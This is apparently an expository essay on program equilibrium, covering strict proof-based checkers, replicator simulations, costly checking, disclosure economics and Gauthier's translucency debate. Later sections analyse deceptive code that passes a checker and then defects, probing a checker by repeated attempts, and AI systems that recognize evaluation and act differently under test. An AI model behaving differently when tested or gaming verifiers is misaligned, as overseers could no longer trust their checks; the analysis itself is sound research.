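| **Hostile** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| **DBot or EBot** | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| **Lenient** | 2 | 2 | −1 |

Hostile scores one point more than the members against Plain and two points fewer against TitForTatBot or Strict, so those two must together make up at least 1/3 of the population to keep it out. This is the same critical share as before, but TitForTatBot now counts toward it.

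TitForTatBot alone cannot keep OBot out. It judges an opponent by what the opponent does to Plain, and OBot cooperates with Plain because Plain cooperates with everybody. TitForTatBot therefore cooperates with OBot, but OBot defects against it because TitForTatBot does not cooperate with Hostile. This gives OBot 3, one point more than the members get. Strict looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with Strict. No such proof exists for OBot, which defects, so Strict defects too and OBot gets 0, two points less than the members. To keep OBot out, there must be at least one Strict for every two copies of TitForTatBot.

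Strict must therefore make up at least a third of the programs that punish defectors, and those programs must make up at least a third of the population, so Strict's minimum share is 1/9. The corner point with this share is 2/3 Plain, 2/9 TitForTatBot and 1/9 Strict. Without TitForTatBot, the minimum share of Strict is 1/3, as in the simple illustration. DBot, EBot and Lenient add no further condition. For example, DBot and EBot would earn more than 2 only if Plain exceeded 3/4 of the population.

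An equilibrium can exist without any population reaching it, so Duclaux and colleagues simulate replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution in which a program's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. They start from 1,000 mixtures of the eight programs, drawn uniformly at random. All 1,000 populations end in full cooperation. Strict survives in every run, with a final share between 15% and 100%, and Plain and TitForTatBot both survive too in 955 runs.

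Full defection is also an equilibrium, but no run ended there. In a population of defectors, a strict checker loses nothing, because it also defects and gets 0. It gets 2 when it meets another strict checker, so its average payoff is slightly higher than Hostile's and its share grows, however small that share is at the start. Growth is slow while strict checkers are rare, because their advantage is proportional to their share.

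This weakness shows when Duclaux and colleagues add two programs built to make trouble. One cooperates with everybody except Strict, and the other cooperates with everybody except Lenient. The first gives Hostile 3 points and Strict 0, so being strict now carries a penalty. With both added, 97.5% of the populations reach full cooperation, and 23 of 1,000 are still at full defection at the end of the longest simulation. The share returns to 100% when Duclaux and colleagues also add two checkers that look for proofs of "if I do this, my opponent does the same". The one that looks for such proofs about cooperation survives alongside Strict. The program that targets Strict does not defect against it, so strict opponents are harder to single out when they come in more than one version.

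Duclaux and colleagues also repeat the analysis under the opposite assumption about proofs of failed searches, so that Strict recognizes DBot and EBot as cooperative. Under this assumption, 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation, and the other 41 remain at full defection.

These simulations are good evidence that strict checkers can make defection unprofitable in a population that also contains exploitable programs. They are weaker evidence that refusing on "unknown" rewards analyzable code. None of the eight authors wrote an obfuscated program, and neither writing analyzable code nor searching for proofs lowers a program's payoff. The closest cases to obfuscation are DBot and EBot, whose cooperation Strict cannot establish in the main analysis. Both get −1 from Strict instead of 2, and neither survives in any of the 1,000 runs. But they also lose to TitForTatBot, so the "unknown"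 verdict is not the only reason they fail.

Critch and colleagues posed a more demanding question as their second open problem: under what conditions does a population containing strict checkers evolve into one in which *every* program rewards legible cooperation? They define this as the fairness property described earlier, which requires a program to cooperate whenever a short proof shows that the opponent cooperates with it. The simulations leave this question open, but they suggest that cooperation can become universal without the property. TitForTatBot lacks it and still survives in 985 of the 1,000 runs. DBot cooperates with TitForTatBot, as a short simulation proves, but TitForTatBot defects against DBot because DBot would exploit Plain. The simulated populations cooperate because no programs that TitForTatBot treats this way remain.

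### Who pays for checking

All the results so far assume that checking is free. Let each strict checker pay m points per game for its proof search. Unconditional cooperators pay nothing, and against cooperative opponents they earn the same 2 points. Checking helps only against a defector, where Strict gets P and Plain gets S. Strict therefore does better than Plain only if

```
(share of defectors)  >  m / (P − S)
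```

With P = 0 and S = −1, the threshold is m, so if a check lowers the checker's score by 0.05 points, checking is worthwhile only when at least 5% of opponents are defectors. Strict checkers drive defectors out, which removes the reason to be strict. Every author would then prefer to submit Plain and rely on other authors' checkers to keep defectors away. Once enough authors do this, strict checkers fall below the critical share and defection becomes advantageous again.

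With the payoffs from before, a population of only Plain, Hostile and Strict has exactly one mixture in which all three programs earn the same. The share of Hostile is m, the share of Strict is 1/3, and the rest is Plain. For m = 0.05 this means 5% defectors, 33% strict checkers and 62% unconditional cooperators, and each program earns 1.85 points per game. The share of Strict has to be just large enough to make Hostile no better than Plain, and neither of those loses points for checking. Lowering m therefore reduces the number of defectors but leaves the amount of checking unchanged.

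Linearizing the replicator equations around this balance shows that small disturbances grow, so the population swings between many strict checkers and many defectors. Strict checkers no longer recover from every low point, because among defectors they earn 2 points times their own share, minus m. If their share falls below m/2, which is 2.5% in the example, they earn less than Hostile and die out. From almost every starting mixture, this three-program population ends in universal defection. The contrast with the 1,000 cooperative runs shows how much free checking contributes to cooperation.

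Real populations could avoid this outcome in two ways. New defectors may keep arriving from outside, so that their share never falls below m and checking remains worthwhile. Or the checkers could start defecting against unconditional cooperators, as PrudentBot, a program proposed by Barasz and colleagues, does. PrudentBot cooperates only if it proves both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent defects against Hostile. It therefore defects against Plain and earns 3 points. Critch and colleagues note that such programs could eliminate unconditional cooperators, which would make it harder for defectors to survive. They ask for an analysis of these populations that accounts for PrudentBot's extra proof search.

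They also asked whether a PrudentBot with a proof budget exists. Duclaux and colleagues constructed one, but its usefulness depends on the open question about proofs of failed searches. A proof that Strict defects against Hostile must show that Strict's search fails. If no such proof fits into the budget, the bounded PrudentBot never reaches mutual cooperation with any of the programs in the study, including Strict and its own copy. If the proofs do fit, it cooperates with both. Until somebody settles the question, it is doubtful that PrudentBot solves free-riding.

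The same tension appears between two players when one can buy information about the other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) describe Alice, who could hand her $100,000 in savings to an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice walks away, both get nothing. For $7,000, Alice can hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out whether it will cooperate or defect. Kovařík and colleagues assume that the assistant can't tell when it is in the sandbox, or at least can't react to it.

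If Alice always checked, Bobble would always cooperate, and she could save the $7,000 by trusting it blindly. If she always trusted blindly, Bobble would defect. In the cooperative equilibrium, both players therefore choose at random:

- Bobble defects with a probability of 7%. The risk of losing $100,000 then costs a blindly trusting Alice $7,000 on average, exactly the price of a check.
- Alice checks with a probability of 5/6 and trusts blindly with a probability of 1/6. A defecting Bobble then gets $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, exactly what it would get by cooperating.

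Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble $25,000. Bobble still defects sometimes, and Kovařík and colleagues prove that this holds generally. Whenever a player checks only some of the time, the information from checking must be worth exactly what it costs, and it would be worth nothing if the other side never defected. They also show that a lower price typically changes how often the other side defects, not how often the checker checks, as in the population of three programs. At a price of $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, but Alice would still check five times out of six. At any positive price there is also a second equilibrium, in which Bobble defects and Alice, expecting this, walks away without checking.

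Bobble has a strong reason to make its code readable enough to bring the price of a check under $20,000, but no reason to go further. If a check costs c thousand dollars, Alice's average gain in the cooperative equilibrium is 25 − 1.25c thousand dollars, which reaches zero at a price of $20,000. Above that price she does better by walking away, and Bobble gets nothing. Below it, Bobble gets $25,000 whatever the price, so any further savings go to Alice.

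Kovařík and colleagues treat the cost of checking as fixed. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) keeps this assumption, but notes that a player who wants to be trusted might make its robot easier to understand or subsidize the cost of simulating it. A subsidy larger than the cost of checking would remove the free-riding problem, because Kovařík and colleagues show that the checker would then always check. The code's author would pay the subsidy as part of c, and a larger c raises the share of strict opponents needed to make analyzable code worthwhile.

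## What an "unknown" verdict says about a program's author

A strict checker defects on "unknown" by rule, without assuming anything about the program's author. Many people would also infer that an author whose code nobody can analyze has something to hide. Economists have studied this inference since the early 1980s, in the case of a seller who knows how good a product is but doesn't disclose it. Their main result supports the inference only under conditions that programs often fail to meet.

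### Why silence counts as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considers a seller who can reveal as much or as little as he likes but cannot lie, because buyers can check every statement for free after the sale. One of his examples is a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. If the seller writes "at least six apples" on it, buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and gotten a higher price. If he writes nothing, they conclude that the box is empty. A seller who foresees this writes the true number. The argument holds even for a monopolist who will never see the buyer again, the kind of seller with the most to gain from misleading people.

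Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about his product and can report them vaguely or leave them out. He can always report everything, so he never chooses a report that leaves buyers with a lower estimate than the full truth would. Buyers' estimates have to be right on average, so if none is too low, none can be too high either. Buyers therefore learn all they need to know from whatever he reports.

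This requires buyers to use the salesman's reports. Milgrom describes another equilibrium in which the buyer ignores all reports, so the salesman reports nothing useful. He excludes it by requiring buyers to act in their own interest on whatever they learn. Likewise, an author gains nothing from writing analyzable code if opponents never read it.

To apply the argument to programs, suppose that there are four equally common kinds, which cooperate with probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Authors can prove this probability without losing any points. Opponents cooperate as often as they expect the program to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 2, 0 and −1, an opponent's cooperation adds 3 points to an author's payoff whether the author's own program cooperates (2 instead of −1) or defects (3 instead of 0). Authors whose opponents know this probability therefore get 0, 1, 2 or 3 points on average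 from their opponents' cooperation. The table starts with all authors silent.

| Probability of cooperation of the silent programs | Points from silence | Who gains by proving |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 | 1.5 | authors of the 2/3 and 1 programs |
| 0 and 1/3 | 0.5 | authors of the 1/3 programs |
| 0 | 0 | nobody |

Every author except the worst ends up proving what their program does. Opponents can then infer that a program without a proof always defects, so they treat "unknown" as a strict checker does.

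### When proofs cost something

The chain can stop early if proofs are costly. For code, the cost c from the previous section might also include revealing trade secrets to competitors who read the source.

Suppose c is 0.6 points. Authors with fully cooperative programs still prove it, because they get 2.4 points by proving, more than the 1.5 from silence. Authors with 2/3 programs would get 1.4 points by proving, so at first they prefer silence. Once the fully cooperative programs have left the silent group, silence earns only 1 point, so authors with 2/3 programs prove too. The chain stops there, because silence now earns 0.5 points and authors with 1/3 programs would get only 0.4 by proving. If c is more than 1.5, nobody proves anything.

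Opponents' expectations also matter. If they assume from the start that every silent program defects, silence earns 0, so the 1/3 programs' authors prefer to prove and get 0.4. Both outcomes are stable, so a skeptical population can obtain proofs that a trusting one does not, even with the same costs.

In 1983, Robert Verrecchia analyzed how managers decide whether to share information about a company with traders when disclosure is costly. As Zhu explains in *Verrecchia (1983)*, a set of lecture slides, the cost leaves traders unsure why a manager is silent. The news may be bad, or good but not good enough to justify the cost. An opponent that meets unanalyzable code faces the same uncertainty about why its author didn't make it analyzable.

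Proofs can also be wasteful. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concludes that sellers disclose more than is socially optimal and that governments should subsidize sales without disclosure. In the example with four kinds of program, authors get 1.5 points on average whether or not anyone proves anything. Proofs only move cooperation from worse programs to better ones, and authors lose c for each.

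However, this assumes that program quality is fixed, whereas authors in a program game also choose how their programs behave. If nobody could prove anything, opponents would treat all programs alike, and each author would earn one point more by submitting Hostile than by submitting Plain. Proofs can therefore create cooperation that would not otherwise exist. Jovanovic warns that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their product.

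### When honest authors have nothing to show

Milgrom's proof assumes that buyers can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests dropping this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way buyers can't check, but doesn't pursue the idea. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers keep quiet about earnings forecasts that would change the share price but not the company's earnings. One explanation is that shareholders don't know whether the managers have any such information. Shareholders then can't tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

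The equivalent in a program game is a cooperative author who cannot give opponents a proof, for example because the program contains a large neural network. The innocent failure rate f is how common such cases are, and Bayes' rule shows how f affects what the verdict means. Suppose 80 out of 100 programs cooperate, and the other 20 defect and are all obfuscated.

- If f is 10%, 8 cooperative programs and 20 defectors receive "unknown". The probability that such a program cooperates is 8/28, or 0.29.
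- If f is 50%, 40 cooperative programs and 20 defectors receive "unknown". The probability is 40/60, or 0.67.

If p is the share of cooperative programs in the population, the general formula is:

```
P(cooperates | "unknown")  =  p·f / (p·f + 1 − p)
```

The table shows the result for three populations.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.25 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **50% cooperative** | 0 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
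| **80% cooperative** | 0 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| **95% cooperative** | 0 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

An "unknown" verdict justifies concluding that the author must be hiding something only in the f = 0 column. When f = 0.1, an author whose program gets this verdict is probably a defector in one population and probably a cooperator in another. The verdict always lowers the estimated probability that the author is a cooperator below p, but often only slightly.

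These numbers also depend on the assumption that every defector obfuscates, which makes "unknown" the strongest possible evidence of defection. But obfuscation only helps a defector against lenient checkers. If only a quarter of the 20 defectors obfuscate and f is 10%, "unknown" covers 8 cooperators and 5 defectors, and the probability that an "unknown" program cooperates rises from 0.29 to 0.62. So when most opponents are strict, an "unknown" verdict may be weaker evidence of bad intent, because defectors have less reason to obfuscate.

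Innocent failures also make silence more attractive to authors who could prove something. Suppose that proofs are free in the example with four kinds of program, but that for each kind, half of the authors cannot produce one. An author who stays silent then gets about 1.17 points, because some of the silent authors have very cooperative programs. An author who could prove a cooperation probability of 1/3 would get only 1 point by proving it, and so stays silent.

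Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, show that predictions about disclosure can depend on why a manager stays silent. In their model of a manager and privately informed investors, a more liquid market makes disclosure more likely if disclosure is costly, but can make it less likely if investors are instead unsure whether the manager is informed.

### What the probability changes

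A strict checker in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not need these probabilities. Defecting against an "unknown" program earns one point more than cooperating, whether the program cooperates with probability 0.29 or 0.67, as long as the program's action stays the same.

But the strict checker loses good partners. Suppose the cooperative programs are also checkers, and cooperate only with programs that cooperate with them. Whenever the strict checker refuses one of them, both defect and each misses out on 2 points. In 100 games with the population above, the strict checker could have earned 160 points from its 80 cooperative opponents. It loses 16 of these points if f is 10% and 80 if f is 50%. When f is 50%, it also can't tell the 40 good partners it refuses from the 20 defectors, since all 60 have the same verdict.

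In other games, the probability does affect the best action. In the example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice could gain $25,000 or lose $100,000 by trusting Bobble's assistant. If she cannot check it, she should trust it only if the probability that it will cooperate is above 80%. When 80% of assistants are cooperative and half of those are unanalyzable, the probability after an "unknown" verdict is 67%, so she should walk away. When 95% are cooperative, the probability is 90%, and trusting the assistant earns her about $13,000 on average.

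Authors who cannot prove anything about their programs may still be able to offer a guarantee. Grossman also considers products whose quality is too expensive to describe or verify. Buyers can't easily judge how well a car was built, but everyone can see whether it breaks down. He shows that if buyers are risk-averse, a seller who offers less than a full warranty against breakdown arouses the same suspicion as a seller who stays silent. In a program game, an unanalyzable program's author could promise to give the other player 3 points if the program defects against a cooperator. The victim would then end up with 2 points, as after mutual cooperation, and the defector with 0. A cooperative author would lose nothing by making this promise, but somebody would have to observe the game and enforce the transfer.

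### Are people skeptical enough?

The theory assumes that readers draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game where a sender chooses whether to disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, so they had reason to expect withholding to work. The working paper *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes the step receivers miss, which is accounting for how the information they see was selected. With immediate feedback after every round, behavior moved toward the theoretical prediction.

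Needless complexity resembles obfuscated code more than silence does, because all the information is there but hard to extract. Jin, Luca and Martin (2018) studied it in *Complex Disclosure* with 294 participants, who each played 30 rounds. In each round, the computer paired the participants at random and showed one member of each pair, the sender, a secret number from 1 to 10. The sender chose a report length from 1 to 20. The computer then generated that many whole numbers between −10 and 10 that added up to the secret number, and the receiver had 60 seconds to guess the secret number from them. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, while senders earned more for high guesses. After each round, both players learned the secret number, the report length and the guess.

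Senders could make a report tedious but not false. If receivers were skeptical enough, every sender with a number above 1 would send the simplest report. But the average report contained 9.7 numbers. More than 72% of the time, senders with a 1 or 2 chose at least 15 numbers, and senders with a 9 or 10 chose five or fewer equally often. Senders with numbers in the middle still chose a long report about a third of the time, even in the second half of the experiment.

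This benefited the senders, because receivers guessed too high when a long report hid a low or middle number. Receivers kept making this mistake in the second half, despite the feedback that had helped them interpret silence.

Jin and colleagues trace the mistake to two causes. About 13% of participants were naive about complexity, which means they overestimated the average secret number behind complex reports. About 34% were overconfident, which means they thought they had solved more problems on an addition test than they had. Suppose a receiver adds up 20 numbers in a hurry and gets 7. Senders rarely hide a 7 behind a long report, so the receiver has likely made an addition error, but an overconfident receiver trusts the result. A statistical model of the guesses did not reproduce the excessive guesses for middle numbers when it included only naivety, but it did when overconfidence was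 added.

The participants were no older than 25 and their task was simple addition, so the percentages may not carry over to people who read code. The questions about beliefs also offered no reward for accuracy. Still, the experiment shows how a reader can fall for obfuscation without being naive about the author's motives. Strict checkers avoid both mistakes because they ignore any conclusion they cannot prove. A person or language model that forms an impression of tangled code could make either mistake.

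### When complexity is a choice

Senders may choose complexity even when nobody makes mistakes. Jin and colleagues describe a model by de Clippel and Rozen (2020) in which the sender's choice takes effect only some of the time and receivers have to work to understand an obfuscated message. Some obfuscated messages therefore come from senders who meant to be clear, much as some cooperative programs fail analysis for innocent reasons. This is enough to stop the chain of disclosure completely. In de Clippel and Rozen's experiment, where receivers had to count colored balls, most senders obfuscated, in line with the model.

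A complex message can also be more informative. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* (2023) reports that the complexity of companies' disclosures does not steadily rise or fall with their performance. In its model, investors differ in skill, and managers can use complexity either to give more precise information or to obfuscate. As a result, markets may react better to a complex release than to a simple one. Asriyan et al. (2023), in *The Good, the Bad and the Complex*, likewise find that low-quality products need not be complex. An author might write complicated code because the program treats different opponents differently, as DBot does, and readers who take complexity as a bad sign would misjudge the program.

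Readers can also have reasons not to analyze what they could understand. In *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity*, Qu, Williams and colleagues (2024) study games in which players want to match each other's actions. They prove that skilled players sometimes choose not to analyze a disclosure because unskilled players cannot use it, and their laboratory experiments support this. If checkers in a population wanted to match each other, code that only the best of them could analyze might bring its author little benefit.

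Limited capacity has a milder effect in a second model by Milgrom. The salesman has N pieces of data, but the buyer can take in only k of them. In the equilibrium that Milgrom constructs, the salesman reports the k most favorable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. For example, an author with ten provable facts about a program and a reader with time for three would present the best three. A fully skeptical reader with unlimited time would assume the worst about the remaining seven, but this reader would not.

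*Complicating to Persuade?* (Perez-Richet and Prady, 2012) models a sender who submits a report to a receiver, such as a certifier, who approves or rejects it. The sender chooses how complex the report is. Good and bad senders choose the same complexity, so the receiver learns nothing from it. If the receiver would reject without further information, senders simplify their reports. If the receiver would approve by default, more complexity makes the receiver less selective, and under some conditions senders make their reports more complex than necessary.

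These two cases resemble the strict and the lenient checker, and the model supports the strict default for the same reason. But it also predicts that *good* senders complicate their reports when the receiver leans toward approval. In a population of lenient checkers, tangled code could therefore be common among cooperative authors too, and a reader would learn little from an "unknown" verdict about which authors to trust.

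## Code that passes the check and then defects

The argument for analyzable code relies on the assumption that an author who plans to defect can get no better verdict than "unknown". With deceptive code, the author gets a certificate of cooperation instead. The table shows each side's payoff in one game against a strict checker, where the possible payoffs are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

| Program | Verdict | Author gets | Checker gets |
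|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzable, cooperates | cooperates | 2 | 2 |
| Defects openly | defects | 0 | 0 |
| Obfuscated, defects | unknown | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive, defects | cooperates | 3 | −1 |

Deceptive code earns its author more than cooperation does, and the checker loses as a result. Refusing to cooperate when the verdict is "unknown" gives no protection, because the checker never reaches that verdict on deceptive code. This policy may even push authors toward deception. A defector can get 3 from a lenient checker, which cooperates on "unknown", by writing code that nobody can analyze, so a false certificate is unnecessary. Against a strict checker, a false certificate is the only way to get 3.

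### When a certificate is worth something

Code cannot pass the check and then defect if the analysis is sound and covers the code that actually runs, which is why Strict is never exploited. Even a clever author can't get around this, because a false sentence has no proof for the checker to find. In practice, though, the analysis can be unsound, or the code analyzed can differ from the code that runs.

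The checker may be unsound. Duclaux and colleagues show that their proof system is sound by arguing that the whole numbers satisfy all of its axioms and that the rules of logic derive only true sentences from true ones. But a checker is software, and a bug in it can produce a false certificate even if the logic is flawless. "Soundy" analyses guarantee nothing about code that uses the features they ignore, and a language model can misread a program.

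The displayed program may not be the one that runs, in which case even a correct proof is about a program that takes no part in the game. Tennenholtz's model excludes this by definition, because the submitted programs determine both players' actions. Outside his model, somebody has to ensure that the analyzed program is the one that runs, and more careful analysis of its text cannot establish that.

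The program may also behave differently in a test than in real play. This is a problem for checkers that observe a program's behavior instead of proving something about it. OBot, for example, passes TitForTatBot's test by cooperating with Plain and then defects against TitForTatBot. Nobody designed OBot to deceive TitForTatBot, but the payoffs are the same as if someone had. Alice's programmer would face this problem too if Bobble's assistant could react to being in the sandbox.

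Strict avoids the problem because it proves a sentence about the game it is playing. If a program cooperates with Strict and defects against Plain, Strict's conclusion about its own game is still correct.

### Undetectable deviations

Duclaux and colleagues study what remains of program equilibrium when such gaps are always available. In their model, a program receives an observation instead of the opponent's code. The observation assigns probabilities to the programs that the opponent may have submitted, and a fixed rule determines which observation each program produces. The opponent knows exactly which program it faces if every program produces a different observation, as in an ordinary program game, and learns nothing if all programs produce the same one.

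Player 1 has undetectable deviations if the following holds for every program p that player 1 might submit, every observation o that player 1's program might receive, and every action x. There is a program p′ such that

- player 2's program observes the same thing whether player 1 submits p or p′, and
- p′ plays x when it receives o.

So for any program player 1 submits and any action player 1 would prefer, there is a lookalike program that plays that action. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria, in which neither player randomizes, are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the underlying game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

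The proof uses one substitution:

1. Take any program equilibrium (p, q), and let a and b be the actions that the two programs play.
2. Suppose that player 1 would do better with another action x against b. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a might be C and x might be D.
3. By the definition, player 1 can submit a lookalike p′ that plays x on the observation that q produces.
4. Player 2's program q observes the same thing as before, so it still plays b.
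5. Player 1 now gets the payoff for x against b, which is higher than before. But (p, q) was an equilibrium, so no such x can exist.
6. The same reasoning applies to player 2. Each action is therefore a best response to the other, which makes (a, b) a Nash equilibrium.

Any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game can still be sustained when players submit programs. Each player submits a program that ignores what it observes and plays that player's equilibrium action. A player who switches programs then changes only their own action, which doesn't raise their payoff.

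In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both programs defect in every pure equilibrium if even one player has undetectable deviations. Steps 1 to 5 show that this player's program defects. If the other program cooperated, the player who submitted it would get −1 and could do better by submitting Hostile.

The proof also uses only part of the definition for each cooperative equilibrium. To break one, player 1 needs a single lookalike of their own program, and it only has to defect against player 2's program in that equilibrium. The theorem requires lookalikes for every program because it covers every possible equilibrium.

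Duclaux and colleagues use a counting argument to show that fully visible code avoids this problem. Player 1 can have undetectable deviations only if each group of programs that look the same to player 2 contains at least one program for each action. With two actions, each group must have at least two programs, so eight programs can produce at most four different observations. If player 2's program sees the code itself, each of the eight programs produces a different observation, so player 1 cannot have undetectable deviations.

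Tests are an intermediate case. If player 2 sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs, player 1 can change its behavior on all other inputs without being noticed. Testing therefore deters defection only if a program can't tell the inputs of the real game from those of the test. Duclaux and colleagues point out that this is the concern with AI systems that recognize when someone is evaluating them. They also compare their theorem to Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle about contracts with workers whose effort the employer can't see. An additional signal can improve such a contract only if it provides information about what the worker did. Likewise, seeing more of a program's code doesn't help the reader if the additional part is unrelated to how the program acts.

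### Cooperation with partial information

Between these extremes, an opponent learns something about the program but cannot identify it. Duclaux and colleagues adapt their programs to this case by having each one add up the probabilities of the opponents it would cooperate with, and cooperate if the sum reaches its caution level, α.

This removes Strict's guarantee. Suppose α is 0.8 and the observation assigns probability 0.9 to a program that provably cooperates and 0.1 to one that defects. The adapted Strict cooperates. Its proof about the first program is correct, but it gets −1 if the opponent is the second.

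Duclaux and colleagues tested how much information cooperation needs by varying the transparency for the eight programs from their population study. Transparency is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the observation removes. In one version, programs look similar if they act similarly, and in the other if their source code is similar. At a caution of 0.5, fully cooperative equilibria first appear at 14% transparency in the behavioral version and 7% in the source-code version. At a caution of 0.8, the behavioral version requires 48%, and at 47% both players defect in every equilibrium. All simulated populations reached full cooperation above the threshold, and none did below it. Programs with a caution of 1, which cooperate only if they are certain, need complete transparency in both versions.

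These low thresholds are less encouraging than they look because they come from a fixed list of eight programs, none written to resemble a cooperator. An author who could add a program that looks like Strict but defects would recreate the situation in the theorem, however much the observation revealed about the other programs.

### How many false certificates the incentive survives

Real checkers are likely to fall between perfect soundness and undetectable deviations. Suppose that all opponents are strict checkers and that they wrongly certify a share e of deceptive defectors. A deceptive author gets T with probability e and otherwise P. An author of analyzable, cooperative code gets R unless an innocent failure occurs, and pays c for making the code analyzable. Analyzable cooperation pays better if

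```
e·T + (1 − e)·P  <  (1 − f)·R + f·P − c
```

Solving for e gives the highest share of false certificates that the incentive can survive:

```
e*  =  [ (1 − f)·(R − P) − c ] / (T − P)
```

With an innocent failure rate f of 0.1 and a cost c of 0.2, the limit is 1.6/3, or about 0.53. The next table shows other values.

| | f = 0 | f = 0.1 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **c = 0** | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
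| **c = 0.2** | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **c = 0.5** | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.17 |

The limit is high because a false certificate gains only one point over honest cooperation, while a failed attempt at deception loses two. With the traditional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the limit falls from 0.53 to 0.40. It rises if deceptive code is harder to write than ordinary code, and would be 0.70 if the extra effort lowered the payoff by 0.5 points.

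Fewer false certificates are tolerable if some opponents are unconditional cooperators, because defectors exploit those anyway. The critical share of strict checkers becomes

```
q*  =  (T − R + c) / [ (T − R) + (1 − f)·(R − P) − e·(T − P) ]
```

With f = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the required share of strict opponents is 0.43 when there are no false certificates, as before. It rises to 0.48 when e is 0.1, 0.63 when e is 0.3, and 1 when e is 0.53. If e is any higher, deception pays even if every opponent is strict.

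A checker that wrongly certifies far fewer than half of all deceptive programs can still fail the condition, because e has to be measured on the programs that authors actually submit, and authors may be able to test programs on a copy of the checker first. Suppose each deceptive program has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. An author who writes eight of them has a 57% chance that at least one passes, which is above the limit. Even if only 1% pass, 76 attempts are enough. A low error rate on an average sample of programs is therefore weak evidence of how the checker performs against authors who can practice. Sound checkers don't have this problem, because no number of attempts produces a proof of a false sentence.

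### Translucent people

In the 1980s, philosophers and economists debated the same question about people. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier tries to show that self-interest gives people a reason to be moral. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, he argues that it is rational to acquire a disposition to act morally toward others who share it, because people with this disposition do as well with each other as anyone can in practice. He also argues that once people have the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

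Gauthier's constrained maximizers cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if they expect the other person to cooperate, and otherwise defect. They resemble strict checkers, but they rely on their judgment of people instead of on proofs. Gauthier's argument does not depend on reputation, so it also applies to a dilemma faced only once, like the program game.

If everyone could see each other's dispositions, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and cheats could never exploit them. If nobody could see dispositions, cheats would do better. Gauthier assumes that people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty. Whether constrained maximizers do better than cheats then depends on how often people judge correctly. Gauthier therefore expects constrained maximizers to get better at recognizing each other and at making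 their own disposition known, which is the human equivalent of writing analyzable code.

The payoffs from before show how good people have to be at this. Let r be the share of constrained maximizers, 1 − f the probability that two of them recognize each other, and e the probability that one of them mistakes a cheat for a cooperator. A constrained maximizer earns 2 points from each successful recognition and loses 1 to each cheat who gets through. A cheat earns 3 points from each constrained maximizer who is fooled. The disposition pays if

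```
2·r·(1 − f) − (1 − r)·e  >  3·r·e

which is the same as      (1 − f) / e  >  1 + 1/(2r)
```

If nearly everyone is a constrained maximizer, they must recognize each other at least 1.5 times as often as they fall for a cheat. This minimum ratio rises to 2 if half of the population are cheats, and to 6 if nine in ten are. So some chance of recognizing a fellow cooperator isn't enough. The limit of 0.53 for false certificates is the most favorable case of the same calculation, with r = 1 and c = 0.2. It falls to 0.35 when half of the opponents are deceptive defectors.

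The main objection to Gauthier is that people would do even better by only seeming trustworthy. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, restates this objection, which he had made to Gauthier earlier. A self-interested person who appears trustworthy would still be admitted to agreements and could then break them whenever that was to their advantage. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this. They would sometimes fail to hide their intentions while negotiating, so on balance they are better off being trustworthy. His reply depends on people being bad enough at pretending. For programs, the corresponding quantity is e, which depends on the checker.

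Parfit has a further objection that translucency doesn't answer. Being trustworthy is useful while people negotiate, because others are then deciding whether to let them into an agreement. But some promises can later be broken secretly and quickly, and people would be better off losing their trustworthiness for just long enough to break them. Parfit considers whether Gauthier could reply that trustworthy people are unable to lose this disposition, and doubts that this is true in the relevant sense. Programs have an advantage over people here, since a submitted program's behavior is fixed by its code, but this helps only if the code that opponents analyzed is the code that runs. An author who can replace the code after the check is in the same position as Parfit's promise-breaker.

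### Mimics and scrutiny

The economist Robert Frank offers a reason why pretending might be hard in a 1987 article and his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988). He proposes that emotions commit people to actions they would not choose by calculation (Collins 2012, *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*). Guilt stops people from cheating when cheating would benefit them, and anger makes them punish a cheat even when doing so harms them. If involuntary signs such as blushing reveal these emotions, others can recognize someone who is committed to honesty, and a cheat has to fake the signs.

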